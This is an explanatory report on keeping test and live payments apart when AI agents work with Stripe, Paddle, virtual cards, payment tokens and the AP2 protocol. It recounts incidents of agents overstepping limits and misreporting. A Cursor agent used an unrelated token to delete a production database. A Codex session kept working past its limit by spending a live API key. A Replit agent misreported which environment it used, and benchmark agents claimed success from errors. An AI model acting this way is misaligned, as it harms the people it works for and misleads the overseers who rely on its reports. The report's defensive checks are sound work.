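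Stripe has also closed a way around the approval rules. It gave sellers until November 30, 2026 to stop using full-access secret keys and untagged restricted keys with the MCP server. Under that schedule, the server has rejected those keys since December with a 401 error that points the client to an OAuth login. Every key that still works there belongs to an agent and is subject to the rules unless the seller deletes the rules. The change covers only the MCP server, so a coding agent that finds an untagged live key in a file can still use it to call Stripe's API directly.

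The move could also accidentally widen some agents' access. An agent connected with a sandbox's secret key could reach only that sandbox. If the developer responds to the error by logging in through OAuth and approves both the live account and the sandbox, the agent can reach both. Creating a new agent key in the same sandbox avoids this.

### Turning off live access

Stripe has separate switches for MCP access to live mode and to sandboxes, so administrators can limit a whole team's agents to test data. An agent then can't reach the live account through the MCP server, whatever prompt it receives. Turning off live access also blocks support agents that have good reason to look up real orders.

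Without the switch, an OAuth session ends 14 days after the user first approves it, even if it is still in use. This limit clears away forgotten connections, but an agent could still do plenty of damage before the session ends.

An administrator who revokes an agent's session removes its access only to the account and environment open in the Dashboard at that moment. Suppose the lamp shop's owner finds that an agent has been issuing real refunds and clicks "Revoke access" while the Dashboard is showing a sandbox. The agent keeps its access to the live account until the owner switches to live mode and revokes the session there too.

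### Rehearsing the approvals

A seller can test a refund agent in a sandbox before using it with real customers, but the test is realistic only if the approval rules also apply there. Stripe does not document whether they do. *Set up two-party approvals* doesn't mention sandboxes. Stripe's *Treasury for agents*, which covers agents that move a business's own money, requires human approval by default for any action that results in "live money movement". That wording suggests that simulated transfers don't need approval, but it may just refer loosely to transfers in general.

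A seller also can't assume that a sandbox starts with the live account's approval rules. Stripe's *Sandbox settings* lists what is and isn't copied into a new sandbox, and approval rules are in neither group. Stripe doesn't copy the settings of Radar, its fraud-detection product. Even if approval rules do run in a sandbox, later changes to the live account don't carry over, so a seller who lowered the live refund limit last week may be testing against the old one.

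A seller can check whether the approval rules run in the sandbox in a few minutes by creating an agent key there and requesting a test refund. If Stripe returns `approval_required`, the rules run. If the refund goes straight through, tests in that sandbox omit the step that matters most in live use, and the developer won't see how the agent handles waiting for approval. The first time the agent gets the error with a real customer, it might tell the customer that the refund is done. It might also try again and create a second request. For a partial refund, a reviewer who approved both requests could pay the customer twice.

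Paddle's setup has a similar gap. A task may work in rehearsal with a sandbox key that has write permissions, then fail on a live connection that can only read. The failure itself is harmless, but an agent connected to both the sandbox and live servers can easily appear to succeed by making the change in the sandbox again.

### Connecting both, or one at a time

Paddle's main reason for connecting both servers is to copy a catalog from the sandbox to the live account. In one of its sample prompts, a user asks for three subscription plans, each with a monthly and a yearly price, and an add-on for extra seats with two prices, for a total of four products and eight prices. Retyping these by hand is tedious and error-prone, but an agent with access to both accounts can read the test catalog and recreate it in the live account.

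To copy the catalog, the model has to read the prices from the sandbox and write them into a new script for the live server, because a script on one server does not reach the other and variables don't carry over between `execute` calls. It could leave out a zero or copy a $1 price that somebody created for a test. If it mixes up the two servers, it might create a second set of products in the sandbox and report that the shop is ready to open.

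Copying the catalog can easily be split into two sessions. In the first, an agent connected only to the sandbox writes the catalog to a file. A person then checks the twelve entries. In the second, an agent connected only to the live account, with permission only to create products and prices, creates them from the file. This takes a few minutes longer, but the person sees the prices before any customer does. Since a business copies its catalog only occasionally, the extra time is a weak reason to leave both servers connected all year.

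A better argument for connecting both is that when a real customer's payment fails, a developer may want an agent to look up what happened and reproduce it with test data. This requires read access to the live account and write access to the sandbox, which Paddle grants by default and a Stripe user can choose on the consent page. With that access, the agent can't refund, charge or cancel anything real, though it can still see private customer data and make a change in the sandbox that somebody wanted in live mode. Copying a catalog instead requires read access to the sandbox and write access to the live account. If the seller leaves that access in place after the copying, the agent will be able to change the live account in every later session.

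One environment is enough for building and testing. Stripe's *Sandboxes* describes a command that lets a coding agent create an anonymous sandbox with working keys without anyone registering an account, so the agent has no live account to confuse with the test one. However, Stripe recommends setting up the MCP server through its plugin for coding agents, which it also promotes as a way to give them "live account data". A developer who installs the plugin just to write checkout code should approve only a sandbox on the consent page.

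When each session is limited to one environment, the person who opens the session chooses the mode and can choose the wrong one. A developer who asks for real invoices in a sandbox-only session will get test invoices and a report that the task succeeded. Still, the person makes this choice once, in a settings file or on a consent page where the account names are visible, while an agent with write access to both modes makes it with every call.

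## Wrong keys in practice: reported mistakes by people and agents

Most of the evidence on wrong keys comes from posts by developers who made the mistake. Hardly anyone has checked these accounts, and several appear on blogs that also advertise the writer's product. Developers who never noticed their mistake are missing from this evidence. The posts can show how a wrong key gets into a system and why it stays there, but not how often this happens.

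### Mistakes that looked like success

Romain's *We Leaked 1,368 Customers into Our LIVE Stripe Account via E2E Tests* describes automated tests that ran against a live account. The tests signed up about 30 made-up users whenever somebody added code to the main version of the company's software, and each signup created a customer record at Stripe. The tests should have used a test key, but somebody had put a live key into the test server's settings while debugging and never changed it back. In about six weeks, the tests added 1,368 fake customers to an account that had perhaps 80 real ones.

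Nobody noticed because creating a customer record costs nothing and doesn't produce an invoice. The company's software listened for Stripe's notifications about invoices and subscriptions, but not about new customers. Romain found the fake customers while looking at the customer list for another reason. If the tests had gone on to buy a plan with a test card, Stripe would have declined the card in live mode and the tests would have failed on the first day.

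The mistake charged nobody, and a script removed the fake customers in about 12 minutes. But the script was arguably riskier than the mistake. It used the live key to delete every customer whose email address matched certain patterns, such as "+test" just before the @ sign, so it would also have deleted any real customer with a matching address. It saved the list of deleted customers only after deleting them.

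In the opposite case, a real shop's server had loaded a test key. In *11,788 ref clicks, $0 revenue*, Tiamat writes as an autonomous agent that runs its own website and sells access to AI services. Because of the test key, visitors who clicked "Subscribe" reached a normal-looking Stripe page that declined their real cards. Tiamat does not say how long this lasted. The post's title gives 11,788 clicks on links to the site, but Tiamat's *A 100-line CI guard for the Stripe test-key bug* gives 10,318. Few of those visitors may have wanted to pay, so the clicks are a poor guide to the lost revenue. The posts also do not show how much of the work a person did.

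Tiamat had a program that followed every checkout link and confirmed that it returned status code 200, which means a web request succeeded. The test checkout also returned 200. Tiamat also reports sending the same checkout request about two dozen times without looking at the start of the ID in the response, which was cs_test_. That ID belongs to a Checkout Session, Stripe's record of one visit to its payment page, and unlike a payment's ID, it shows whether the mode is test or live.

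In *My Stripe Reports Were Against the Wrong Account for Weeks*, Whoff reports using the right mode but the wrong account. Whoff runs several projects, each with its own Stripe account, and describes the business as AI-operated. Every morning, a script compiled a revenue report from recent charges. For three weeks, it collected those charges from the account of a former client whose project had ended six months earlier.

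When it started, Whoff's command line loaded an old settings file that still contained the client's live key. The script then read the current project's settings with a library called dotenv, which by default does not replace a value that already exists, so the correct key in those settings had no effect.

The reports looked plausible because the client's account was small too. Whoff discovered the error when a known payment was missing from the results, and took two hours to find the cause. The error made three weeks of reports useless, but a script that issued refunds could have paid the client's customers. Stripe's *Go-live checklist* warns that storing keys in several places leads to bugs, and recommends replacing keys regularly and just before going live. If the client had replaced its key when the project ended, Whoff's script would have failed on its first run.

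### Agents that reached production

An agent can also move from a test environment to production on its own, or persuade its user to do so. *Agent pushed me into extreme and unintended API charges* is a forum post by a novice programmer using Replit, whose agent builds apps from a description. The agent recommended a travel data service from Amadeus, then suggested switching from the service's test environment to production to get better results. The user obtained production keys, and the app was then connected to both environments.

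The agent got stuck in an error loop and within a few days sent production nearly 90,000 requests, most of which failed. According to the user, it often reported using the test environment when it was using production, and vice versa. The user found out by checking the usage figures and put the charges at about $2,000, but later wrote that no bill had arrived, so the final cost may have been nothing.

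The charges in that case were fees for data, not payments by customers. For Stripe payments, Replit has its agent start in a sandbox and leaves the switch to live mode to the user. The agent could still give the same bad advice, for instance by suggesting that the user try a feature live when it can't get the feature to work in the sandbox.

The deletion of PocketOS's production database is better documented, because both the customer and its hosting company published accounts. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates it to April 24, 2026. PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, says that an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. Crane describes these steps:

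1. The agent ran into credentials that did not match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
4. It sent one deletion request with that token, and Railway's API carried it out without asking for confirmation.

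Deleting the volume took nine seconds and erased the production database and the backups stored with it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation fits the events, but a model's later account of its own behavior is weak evidence of what caused it.

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the request and adds that the company later recovered the data. Crane says customers could not limit Railway's tokens to one environment or one kind of action. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that it didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. Railway has since changed its API so that customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours, as they already could in its dashboard.

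The deletion affected payments even though the agent didn't use a Stripe key. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, so its newest customers were missing from its database while Stripe continued to bill them. Because Stripe's records were stored outside the deleted volume, they helped Crane rebuild the rental firms' bookings.

In July 2026, another agent mistook a production database for a disposable one. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on a developer's Reddit post, describes how an agent running Claude Opus 5 was changing a website's database with a tool called Prisma. One Prisma command wipes and rebuilds a "shadow" database. The agent gave the production database's address to that command, which reset all 22 tables. The site was a personal project, and the developer could restore most of the data.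 Prisma could not detect that the agent had given it the wrong database. Similarly, Stripe cannot detect the mistake when an agent that believes it is testing sends a live key.

The best-documented case of an agent spending money comes from a developer who was using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a subscription plan. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, the developer describes telling ten sessions to keep working until each had analyzed its batch of images and videos. One session wrote programs that sent the work to OpenAI's API, which charges by use. The programs took a live key from the developer's app settings, which were in the same folder. On July 19, 2026, they made 1,917 requests that cost about $453. They also used a Google key from the same file, but the developer cannot separate that cost from the cost of the app's normal use.

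The developer believes the session reached its subscription limit and the agent then found another way to continue. A usage export and invoices support the charges, but the order of events is less certain because the first program's code appears at the beginning of the saved transcript and the limit notice at the end. The developer had told the agent not to use ChatGPT's website but had not mentioned paid APIs.

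The developer found the charges on the billing page. The agent's own request log didn't show them because separate programs had made the requests. The month's bill was $812.47, despite a $600 spending limit. As one reader pointed out, the agent had treated access to a key that costs money to use as permission to spend that money. An agent that finds a live Stripe key during a test could do the same.

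Such access does not always cause harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who let coding agents run commands without approval in environments that held production credentials. Two of the agents deleted tables in production databases, but the developers had created those tables as scratch space and lost nothing. With a different task, the same access could have led to a loss like PocketOS's. Setups that haven't caused damage rarely become public, so published incidents don't show how many agents can reach production.

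### What Stripe's benchmark measured

Stripe's benchmark of coding agents does not test how they choose between test and live keys, though a controlled experiment could. *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?*, by Liang and Ho, describes the benchmark's 11 environments, which Stripe published in March 2026. In each one, the agent gets a shop's code, a database and test keys, and must complete a job such as moving the shop to a newer checkout page. Automated graders then run the finished software, and some also check Stripe for the expected result, such as a successful checkout in test mode.

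In Stripe's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on four tasks that combined server code with a web page, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 73% on two sets of exercises about particular Stripe features. Newer models have since replaced both. InfoQ's *Stripe Benchmark Shows AI Agents Build Integrations but Struggle with Validation* (2026) notes that Stripe gives no overall success rate. These scores don't show whether an agent would avoid a live key, because Stripe supplied test keys and describes no task in which a live key was available.

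Liang and Ho report that some agents checked their work by sending an invented customer ID, received an error and concluded that the software was working. Stripe returns a similar error when a request uses a test key with a real customer's ID. An agent with this habit could connect a live shop to a sandbox, see the error and report success.

In another task, an agent had to make a test purchase without instructions about how to pay. In one run it used Link, Stripe's digital wallet. That was a good solution in test mode, but with a live key and a browser logged in to the developer's Link account, doing the same could spend the developer's money.

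A benchmark could directly measure which key agents choose by putting a test key and a fake live key in the same folder and sending all requests to an imitation of Stripe. Researchers could count how often agents use the fake live key, with and without a clear instruction to run a test.

### Real goods for simulated payments

A seller can lose goods to a test payment if the shop's software treats it as money received. Stripe usually notifies the software of a successful payment through a webhook, a message sent to the seller's server. Test payments also trigger these messages, with `livemode` set to false. A program that checks only the message type will ship orders for test payments too.

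Test messages can reach a live server even when every key is correct. This happens with Connect, Stripe's product for platforms that handle payments for other businesses. According to Stripe's *Connect account webhook configurations*, if a business has connected to a platform in live mode, Stripe sends both live and test events for that business to the platform's live address. Stripe recommends that platforms check `livemode` on each event.

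Suppose the lamp shop sells through a marketplace that uses Connect and ships the goods itself. The shop asks an agent to test the checkout, and the agent orders ten $40 lamps with the card number 4242 4242 4242 4242. Stripe sends ten messages to the marketplace's live address. Their signatures are valid because the messages do come from Stripe. If the marketplace ships on the strength of these messages alone, it sends out $400 worth of lamps that nobody has paid for. One extra condition prevents this:

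```php
if ($event->type === 'payment_intent.succeeded'
    && $event->livemode === true) {
    shipOrder($event->data->object);
}
```

Sellers can also lose goods when a separate shipping service fulfills a test order. Zendrop, which fulfills orders for Shopify stores, imports test orders along with real ones. It charges the seller for a test order only if it fulfills the order, so the seller should turn off automatic fulfillment before testing and cancel the test order afterwards. An agent that relies only on the store's test mode could place a test order that Zendrop ships at the seller's expense.

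Sellers may not notice test mode for a long time. In the Shopify forum thread *Message "Your payment gateway was in test mode when this order was created"*, a merchant reports finding that a store had been in test mode for over a year. But the merchant also saw payouts, which test payments do not produce, so the store may have had a different problem. A seller who has shipped goods after test payments has no completed charge to collect, but can ask the customers to pay.

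### A start-up check

After finding the fake customers, Romain added a check that stops the software from starting on the test server if its key begins with sk_live_. This would have caught the original mistake, but it lets through restricted live keys, which begin with rk_live_. A seller who follows Stripe's advice to use restricted keys therefore gets no protection from the check. It is safer to list the prefixes that the program may accept:

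```python
import os, sys

TEST_PREFIXES = ("sk_test_", "rk_test_", "rkcs_test_")
key = os.environ.get("STRIPE_SECRET_KEY", "")

if not key.startswith(TEST_PREFIXES):
    sys.exit("Refusing to start: not a known Stripe test key.")
```

The third prefix belongs to the anonymous sandboxes that Stripe's command-line tool can create. If the list left it out, the program would refuse a harmless key and the developer would have to add the prefix. That is a small nuisance compared with accepting an unfamiliar live key. The two rules give these results:

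| Key in the settings | Reject sk_live_ | Accept only test prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| sk_live_ | Stops | Stops |
| rk_live_ | Starts | Stops |
| sk_org_ | Starts | Stops |
| No key | Starts | Stops |
| sk_test_ from a colleague's sandbox | Starts | Starts |

A production server needs the reverse rule, which accepts only keys that begin with sk_live_ or rk_live_. This would have stopped Tiamat's shop from opening with a test key. Tiamat instead wrote a script that requests a checkout after each update and reads the session ID, and published two versions of it. One reports that Stripe is in live mode unless it finds cs_test_ in the response, so a server that returns nothing also passes. The safer version passes only if the ID begins with cs_live_.

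Tiamat also suggests running the script against the staging server if the production checkout requires a login, reasoning that both servers load the same settings file. Sellers should not copy this arrangement, because the check would pass only if staging had a live key, and tests there could then create real customers or charges, as Romain's did.

### Keys that the check misses

Checking the prefix wouldn't have helped Whoff, because both accounts had live keys. Whoff's scripts now look for a product that should exist in the right account and stop if they can't find it. This works as long as no other account has a product with the same ID. But Stripe's go-live checklist tells sellers to reuse their test IDs when they recreate objects in live mode, so a product with a chosen ID may exist in both places. Comparing the account's own ID is more direct:

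```python
import stripe

stripe.api_key = key
account = stripe.Account.retrieve()

if account.id != os.environ["EXPECTED_STRIPE_ACCOUNT"]:
    sys.exit("Refusing to start: this key is for another account.")
```

This also catches a key from a colleague's sandbox. The program still needs the prefix check, because the legacy test mode shares an account with live mode. The expected ID should also come from somewhere other than the file that holds the key. If Whoff's old settings file had contained both the client's key and the client's account ID, the two would have matched and the check would have passed.

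Neither check covers a second key elsewhere on the machine, because both run when the shop's software starts and test only the key it is about to use. An agent can write a separate program without the checks, as the agent did in the Codex session, and give that program any key it can find.

Stripe's command-line tool is one place where an agent might find a live key. The sample settings in its documentation list a live key and a test key a few lines apart. The tool now keeps browser logins in the operating system's secure storage where possible. According to earlier Stripe documentation, it saved them in a settings file that remained after a user uninstalled the tool, so a developer who removed it months ago may still have a live key on their laptop.

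If the developer has logged in to the tool and approved live mode, the agent can run `stripe switch` with the `--live` option, and later commands will use the live account without the agent having to find a key.

Before starting an agent, a developer can search for leftover keys with a command such as this one, which prints the names of matching files but not the keys:

```sh
grep -rlE '(sk|rk)_live_|sk_org_' ~/projects ~/.config
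```

The search covers only the folders named in the command, so it misses keys in secure storage or in settings already loaded into memory. `stripe login list` shows which accounts the command-line tool's current login can reach and whether live mode is available for each.

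## Virtual cards and payment tokens with a spending limit

The keys, sandboxes and start-up checks described so far belong to sellers. An agent that shops for a buyer on an ordinary website has none of them. The seller's key determines whether a payment is a test or real, and the site gives shoppers no way to switch. If the shop uses Stripe, the agent can sometimes tell which it is from the prefix of the publishable key.

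A developer can test whether a shopping agent can complete an order by having it stop at the pay button, building an imitation shop, or letting it spend real money. A virtual card with a spending limit makes real spending less risky, but if the agent orders a $40 lamp with it, somebody still pays $40 and the shop ships the lamp.

### Real cards and simulated cards

Businesses can create virtual cards for their agents through services such as Stripe Issuing and Lithic. Both have a sandbox with simulated cards that cannot buy anything from a shop. Stripe's *Testing Issuing* explains a business can use these cards to simulate purchases within its own Stripe account, but not for external purchases. Lithic's sandbox is not connected to the card networks, according to *Simulating Card Transactions*, so a shop's payment request cannot reach it.

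| Card the agent enters | Stripe shop in live mode | Stripe shop in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Real virtual card | Real payment, within the card's limits | Stripe refuses the card |
| Published test card | Stripe declines the card | Simulated payment |
| Simulated card from an issuer's sandbox | No purchase | Not supported |

Each kind of sandbox tests only part of a purchase. In the shop's sandbox, the developer can test a real checkout with a fake card. In the issuer's sandbox, the developer can test the card's limits, but types in a shop name and an amount instead of going through a checkout. In Lithic's example, the developer creates a card with a $10 limit, simulates a $20 payment and gets a message that the payment exceeds the limit. This is a good way to check a card's settings before an agent gets the card, but it doesn't show what the agent will do at a checkout.

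A developer can also create a real card by mistake. At Stripe, the key determines whether a new card is real, and the usual `livemode` field on the card's record shows which it is. Lithic has separate web addresses for its sandbox and for production, according to its *Environments* page. The `environment` setting in Lithic's code library sets the address and defaults to production, according to *Generate a Transaction*. A developer who forgets this setting and supplies a production key will get a real card. The agent may not notice, because it needs only a card number, an expiry date and a security code at the checkout.

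### How an issuer decides on one payment

Suppose a business wants a card for its agent with a limit of $50 per payment and $100 per day. With the settings in Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, the request looks like this in PHP:

```php
$card = $stripe->issuing->cards->create([
  'type' => 'virtual',
  'status' => 'active',
  'currency' => 'usd',
  'cardholder' => $agentCardholderId,
  'spending_controls' => [
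    'spending_limits' => [
      ['amount' => 5000, 'interval' => 'per_authorization'],
      ['amount' => 10000, 'interval' => 'daily'],
    ],
  ],
]);
```

When the agent enters this card at the lamp shop, the card network passes the request to Stripe, which here does the issuer's work. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* describes the decision:

1. Stripe checks that the card is active and that the business has at least $40 in its Issuing balance, the money available for card purchases.
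2. It compares the payment with the card's spending controls, which can cover the amount, the total for a period, the seller's category and the seller's country. If the payment breaks any of them, Stripe declines it.
3. If the business has set up real-time approval, Stripe sends the details to the business's server and waits two seconds for an answer. If none comes, Stripe follows the default that the business has chosen. Without real-time approval, Stripe approves the payment.
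4. Stripe sends the decision back through the card network. If it has approved the payment, it also holds $40 of the balance.

Categories describe types of business. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* suggests that a travel agent's card should work only at airlines and hotels. A category can't distinguish a lamp from a sofa in the same shop, and controls for individual sellers are still in private preview. A limit for one category doesn't apply to others, so if a business sets only a $50 limit for furniture stores, the agent can spend more elsewhere. Stripe's default limit of $500 a day applies only to cards without spending limits, so this card apparently loses it, which leaves a default ceiling of $10,000 per payment.

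Real-time approval lets the business take the agent's task into account. Stripe's example attaches an order number and the name of an allowed seller to the card, and the business's server can compare these with each request. The server could also record that a task is a test and decline every payment for it. Stripe has no built-in setting for this, so the business has to write the check itself.

A business can also limit how many times an agent uses a card. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* describes virtual cards that Stripe cancels after a chosen number of payments, which can be one. An authorization of $1 or less counts as a payment only if the shop captures it, because many shops check a card with a small authorization that they never capture.

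Lithic offers similar controls but counts some of them differently. According to Lithic's *Spend Limits*, each card can have one spend limit, so the business would set that to $50 per payment and add the $100 daily limit as a velocity rule. Velocity rules restrict the value or number of payments in a period (*Velocity Limit Rules*).

| | Stripe | Lithic |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a day | Midnight UTC | Midnight Eastern time, or a rolling window |
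| Number of payments | Stripe cancels the card after a set number | A rule can cap the number in a period |
| No answer to a real-time request | The business's chosen default | Decline |
| Delay in spending totals | Up to 30 seconds | No figure given |

### An agent that repeats the order

Suppose a developer gives an agent the card with the $50 and $100 limits and asks it to check that it can buy from the lamp shop. The agent mistakes the shop for a test site, so it places another order after each successful one.

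| Order | Amount | Day's total if approved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $40 | Approved |
| 2 | $40 | $80 | Approved |
| 3 | $40 | $120 | Declined |

Each order is under $50, so only the daily limit stops the agent. The loss is $80, or less if the shop takes the lamps back. At other prices the loss could reach $100, since two $50 orders would use up the whole daily limit.

The $80 is the loss for one Stripe day, which starts at midnight UTC, or 7 p.m. in New York in winter. An agent that starts at 6:50 p.m. could buy two lamps before 7 and two more just after, spending $160 in under half an hour. Lithic's rolling 24-hour window would prevent this. Neither kind of daily limit stops a test that someone forgets to turn off, which could cost $560 in a week. A single-use card would have limited the agent to one lamp, and a lifetime limit of $100 would have held the total to $80.

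Refunding a purchase may not restore the agent's budget. In Lithic's example, a card with a monthly limit of $1,000 makes a $900 purchase and gets a full refund four days later. Lithic still declines another $900 purchase on day 10, because it counts refunds only toward lifetime spend limits. A test that charges real money by mistake can therefore block a real purchase weeks later.

### Payments that exceed or escape the limit

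The total is $80 if the agent orders one lamp at a time and the shop charges the approved amount. Card issuers document several situations in which it can be higher.

Spending totals take time to update. Stripe reports a delay of up to 30 seconds, and Highnote, another card-issuing company, reports 15. Lithic says only that payments may exceed a limit "in some edge cases". If an agent used ten browser sessions to place ten orders within those 30 seconds, all ten could pass in the worst case, for a total of $400. The $50 limit on each payment would still work, because Stripe can apply it without adding up earlier payments. A business can also limit spending by keeping its Issuing balance low. Stripe deducts each approved amount from that balance and mentions no delay, but other cards may draw on the same balance.

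Shops can also capture more than the issuer approved. Stripe's example is a payment authorized at $75 that settles at $92. If the lamp shop added $15 for shipping after the authorization, the agent's $40 payment would become $55, above the card's $50 limit. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, spending controls do not apply to captures, and captures of approved payments always succeed. Most captures arrive within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies have up to 31 days to submit them.

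Freezing the card doesn't stop these captures either. If the developer freezes it after two orders, the agent can't buy a third lamp, but the shop can still collect the $80. The developer has to ask the shop to cancel the orders before it captures the money. A business can dispute an overcharge, such as the extra $17 in Stripe's example, within 110 days after the payment clears. The developer couldn't dispute the lamps as an overcharge, since the shop charged the agreed price on a valid approval.

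In a force post, the seller takes the money without first getting authorization. Card network rules require issuers to process these payments, so the spending limit doesn't stop them. Stripe describes a single-use card that is canceled after a $15 payment, then charged another $5 through a force post. Procurify's *Spending card (negative balance)*, a help page for businesses whose cards run on Stripe, adds that a seller might capture money even after a decline. The third lamp could then still cost $40. Lithic's *Transaction Flow* notes that force posts can be a sign of bad behavior by the seller, so a reputable lamp shop is unlikely to send one.

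Developers can't always test this case in a sandbox. According to Lithic's page, its sandbox cannot yet simulate a force post. Stripe's sandbox can, and so can the simulator that Galileo, another company that processes card payments for issuers, describes in *Force-Post Simulation*.

A card network may also answer for the issuer when the issuer's system takes too long. For most Lithic customers the network then declines the payment, but some large customers can have it approve instead. A business that has chosen approval could decline the payment for the third lamp and later find that the network had approved it.

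A limit on one card does not cover the agent's other cards. With three cards like the one above, the agent could spend $240 a day on lamps. Stripe lets a business set a limit across all of a cardholder's cards instead, and a replacement card shares the limits of the card it replaces. But businesses with the right access can let agents create cards and cardholders through Stripe's MCP server. Such an agent could respond to the decline by creating a new card. If it set no limits, the default of $500 a day would allow 12 more lamps. If it created the card under a new cardholder, the old cardholder's limit would not apply.

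Subscription charges can each stay under every limit and still add up. If the agent "tests" the signup page of a $40 monthly service, the charge goes through every month. Card expiry may not stop the charges, because Stripe permits recurring payments on expired cards. To stop them, the business has to cancel the card or deactivate the cardholder. It should also cancel the subscription, because otherwise it may still owe the seller.

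A single-use card may not stop the first charge after a free trial. The service typically checks the card without charging it, and neither a $0 check nor an uncaptured $1 authorization uses up the card's one payment. The card is still active when the trial ends, so the first $40 charge can go through weeks after the test. Stripe then cancels the card, and later charges fail.

### Tokens for one seller

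Some shops let an AI application pay with a token instead of a card number. Stripe's version, the Shared Payment Token, works with the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard that Stripe and OpenAI developed for purchases through AI applications. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the token refers to a payment method stored in the Stripe account of the agent's operator. Each token is limited to one seller and has a maximum amount and an expiry time, and the operator can revoke it at any time.

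To buy the lamp, the agent's software creates a token for the lamp shop with a $40 limit and sends it to the shop. The shop attaches the token to a PaymentIntent in place of a card, and Stripe notifies both sides when the shop uses it. The token shown in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has a $10 limit and expires 24 hours after it is created. Its record also shows how much the seller has captured so far. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* lists reaching the amount limit as one reason a token stops working.

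A token therefore limits spending on the repeated order better than the card did, provided the agent has only one token. The first lamp uses up the $40, so a second charge with the same token should fail. But software that creates a new token for every order removes this protection, because each token has its own maximum and none limits the day's total. A business can get both protections by creating its tokens from a Stripe Issuing card, whose daily limit should then apply to all of them together.

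The operator can also let the seller save the payment method for later purchases, an option described in Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken*. This option is meant for when the customer is present at checkout. A developer testing a single purchase has no reason to turn it on, and the saved payment method may remain after the token expires.

Test and live tokens are easier to tell apart than test and live card numbers. The token's ID doesn't show the mode (the ID of Stripe's sample test token starts with `spt_`), but both the agent's and the seller's records of the token have a `livemode` field, and the seller's ID in the test example starts with `profile_test_`. An agent's software can check the field and the seller's ID before it sends the token, whereas an agent that types a card number into a web page can't make these checks.

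Sellers can make test tokens without involving an agent. Stripe's *Create a test SharedPaymentGrantedToken* describes a web address that does this only in test mode, and its example uses a test key and the test card pm_card_visa. As before, the key determines the mode, but here the operator and the seller each have their own key. Stripe doesn't let objects from one mode work in the other, so a test token should fail at a live shop. If both sides use live keys, the payment is real even if someone thinks it is a test.

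The seller can also check the mode before the payment goes through. Stripe's *Manage your agentic commerce integration* describes an optional approval request that Stripe sends to the seller's server just before an agent's checkout completes. The request includes a `livemode` field, which shows whether the payment is live or a test, and Stripe declines the payment if the server doesn't respond within four seconds. Stripe's sample code approves every request without reading that field, so a seller who copies it won't catch a payment made in the wrong mode. A seller who does read the field still can't tell whether the buyer meant a live payment as a test. A signed mandate, which records what the buyer has permitted, could in principle include that information.

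Not every shop can accept these tokens yet. Stripe's guide labels them a private preview, but *Shared Payment Tokens*, documentation from the billing company Lago, describes a public preview that requires Stripe to enable a feature on the seller's account.

### Trying a live checkout with a real card

A spending limit doesn't make it acceptable for sellers to test their own live checkout. Stripe's Services Agreement bans live-mode tests with real payment details, and a virtual card with a $50 limit is a real payment method. The lamp shop's owner shouldn't send an agent to buy a lamp from the shop with such a card and then refund the purchase.

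A business owner describes doing much the same without an agent in the Webflow forum thread *Testing Stripe payment before going live*. The owner made a live payment, refunded it, and then learned, three weeks before the planned opening, that Stripe had declared the account ineligible. The owner blames the refund and had asked Stripe to reconsider. Only the owner's side is public, and Stripe may have had other reasons. Still, losing the account would cost a new shop far more than a lamp.

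Sellers can do most of their testing in a sandbox and then check the live checkout without paying. They can do this by opening a checkout and confirming that its ID starts with cs_live_, as Tiamat's script does. A real customer then makes the first payment.

The ban appears in Stripe's instructions to sellers, so it probably doesn't cover a developer who sends a shopping agent to somebody else's shop as a customer. The shop will treat the order as genuine and pack the item, and it may not get its processing fee back if it refunds the order. A developer who needs more than an occasional order should ask the shop for access to a test version of its site.

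### Limits above and below the price

A spending limit caps the loss from a mistaken test, but it must be at least $40 for the agent to buy the lamp. At that limit, the issuer would approve a $40 charge whether the agent meant it as a test or a purchase. The limit can block the test charge only if it is below the lamp's price, which would also block the real purchase.

An inactive card can still be useful for testing. A developer can give it to the agent, let the agent go through a real checkout and expect the payment to fail at the last step. However, the agent can't practice anything that comes after payment, and a long series of declined cards may look like fraud to the shop. Setting a Lithic card's spend limit to zero doesn't have the same effect, because zero means no limit for that setting. A velocity rule with a limit of zero does block the payments it covers.

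A spending limit doesn't protect against a simulated payment that should have been real. If the business mistakenly gives its agent a card from the issuer's sandbox, the agent can't buy the lamp, whatever the card's limit, but the error does show up at checkout.

In the repeated lamp order, the declined third payment is the first sign of a problem, and the agent may misread it. Test environments also simulate declines, so an agent that believes it is testing could report that the shop handles declined cards correctly. The business should therefore have declines and large totals reported to a person. Stripe suggests notifying the cardholder when spending reaches, for example, 80% of the limit. With a $100 daily limit, that alert would arrive after the second lamp purchase.

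## The Agent Payments Protocol: what a signed mandate says about test and live

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard that Google published in September 2025. The user signs a mandate, which is a record of what an agent may buy, and the seller and the payment companies check it before any money moves. AP2 leaves the payment itself to cards, bank transfers or stablecoins.

Version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), released in April 2026, has no field that marks a purchase as test or live. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the contents of every mandate and receipt, and all of them could be identical in a test and a real purchase. Keeping the two apart depends on things outside the mandate, such as which signatures a shop trusts and which payment company it uses.

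The first version had three mandates. The user signed an Intent Mandate that stated a goal in free text, the seller signed a Cart Mandate that listed the items and prices, and a Payment Mandate authorized the payment method. Version 0.2 replaced these with a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate, but some security studies from 2026 still use the old names.

### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification, defines five roles. One company can fill several of them. In the lamp order, they could look like this:

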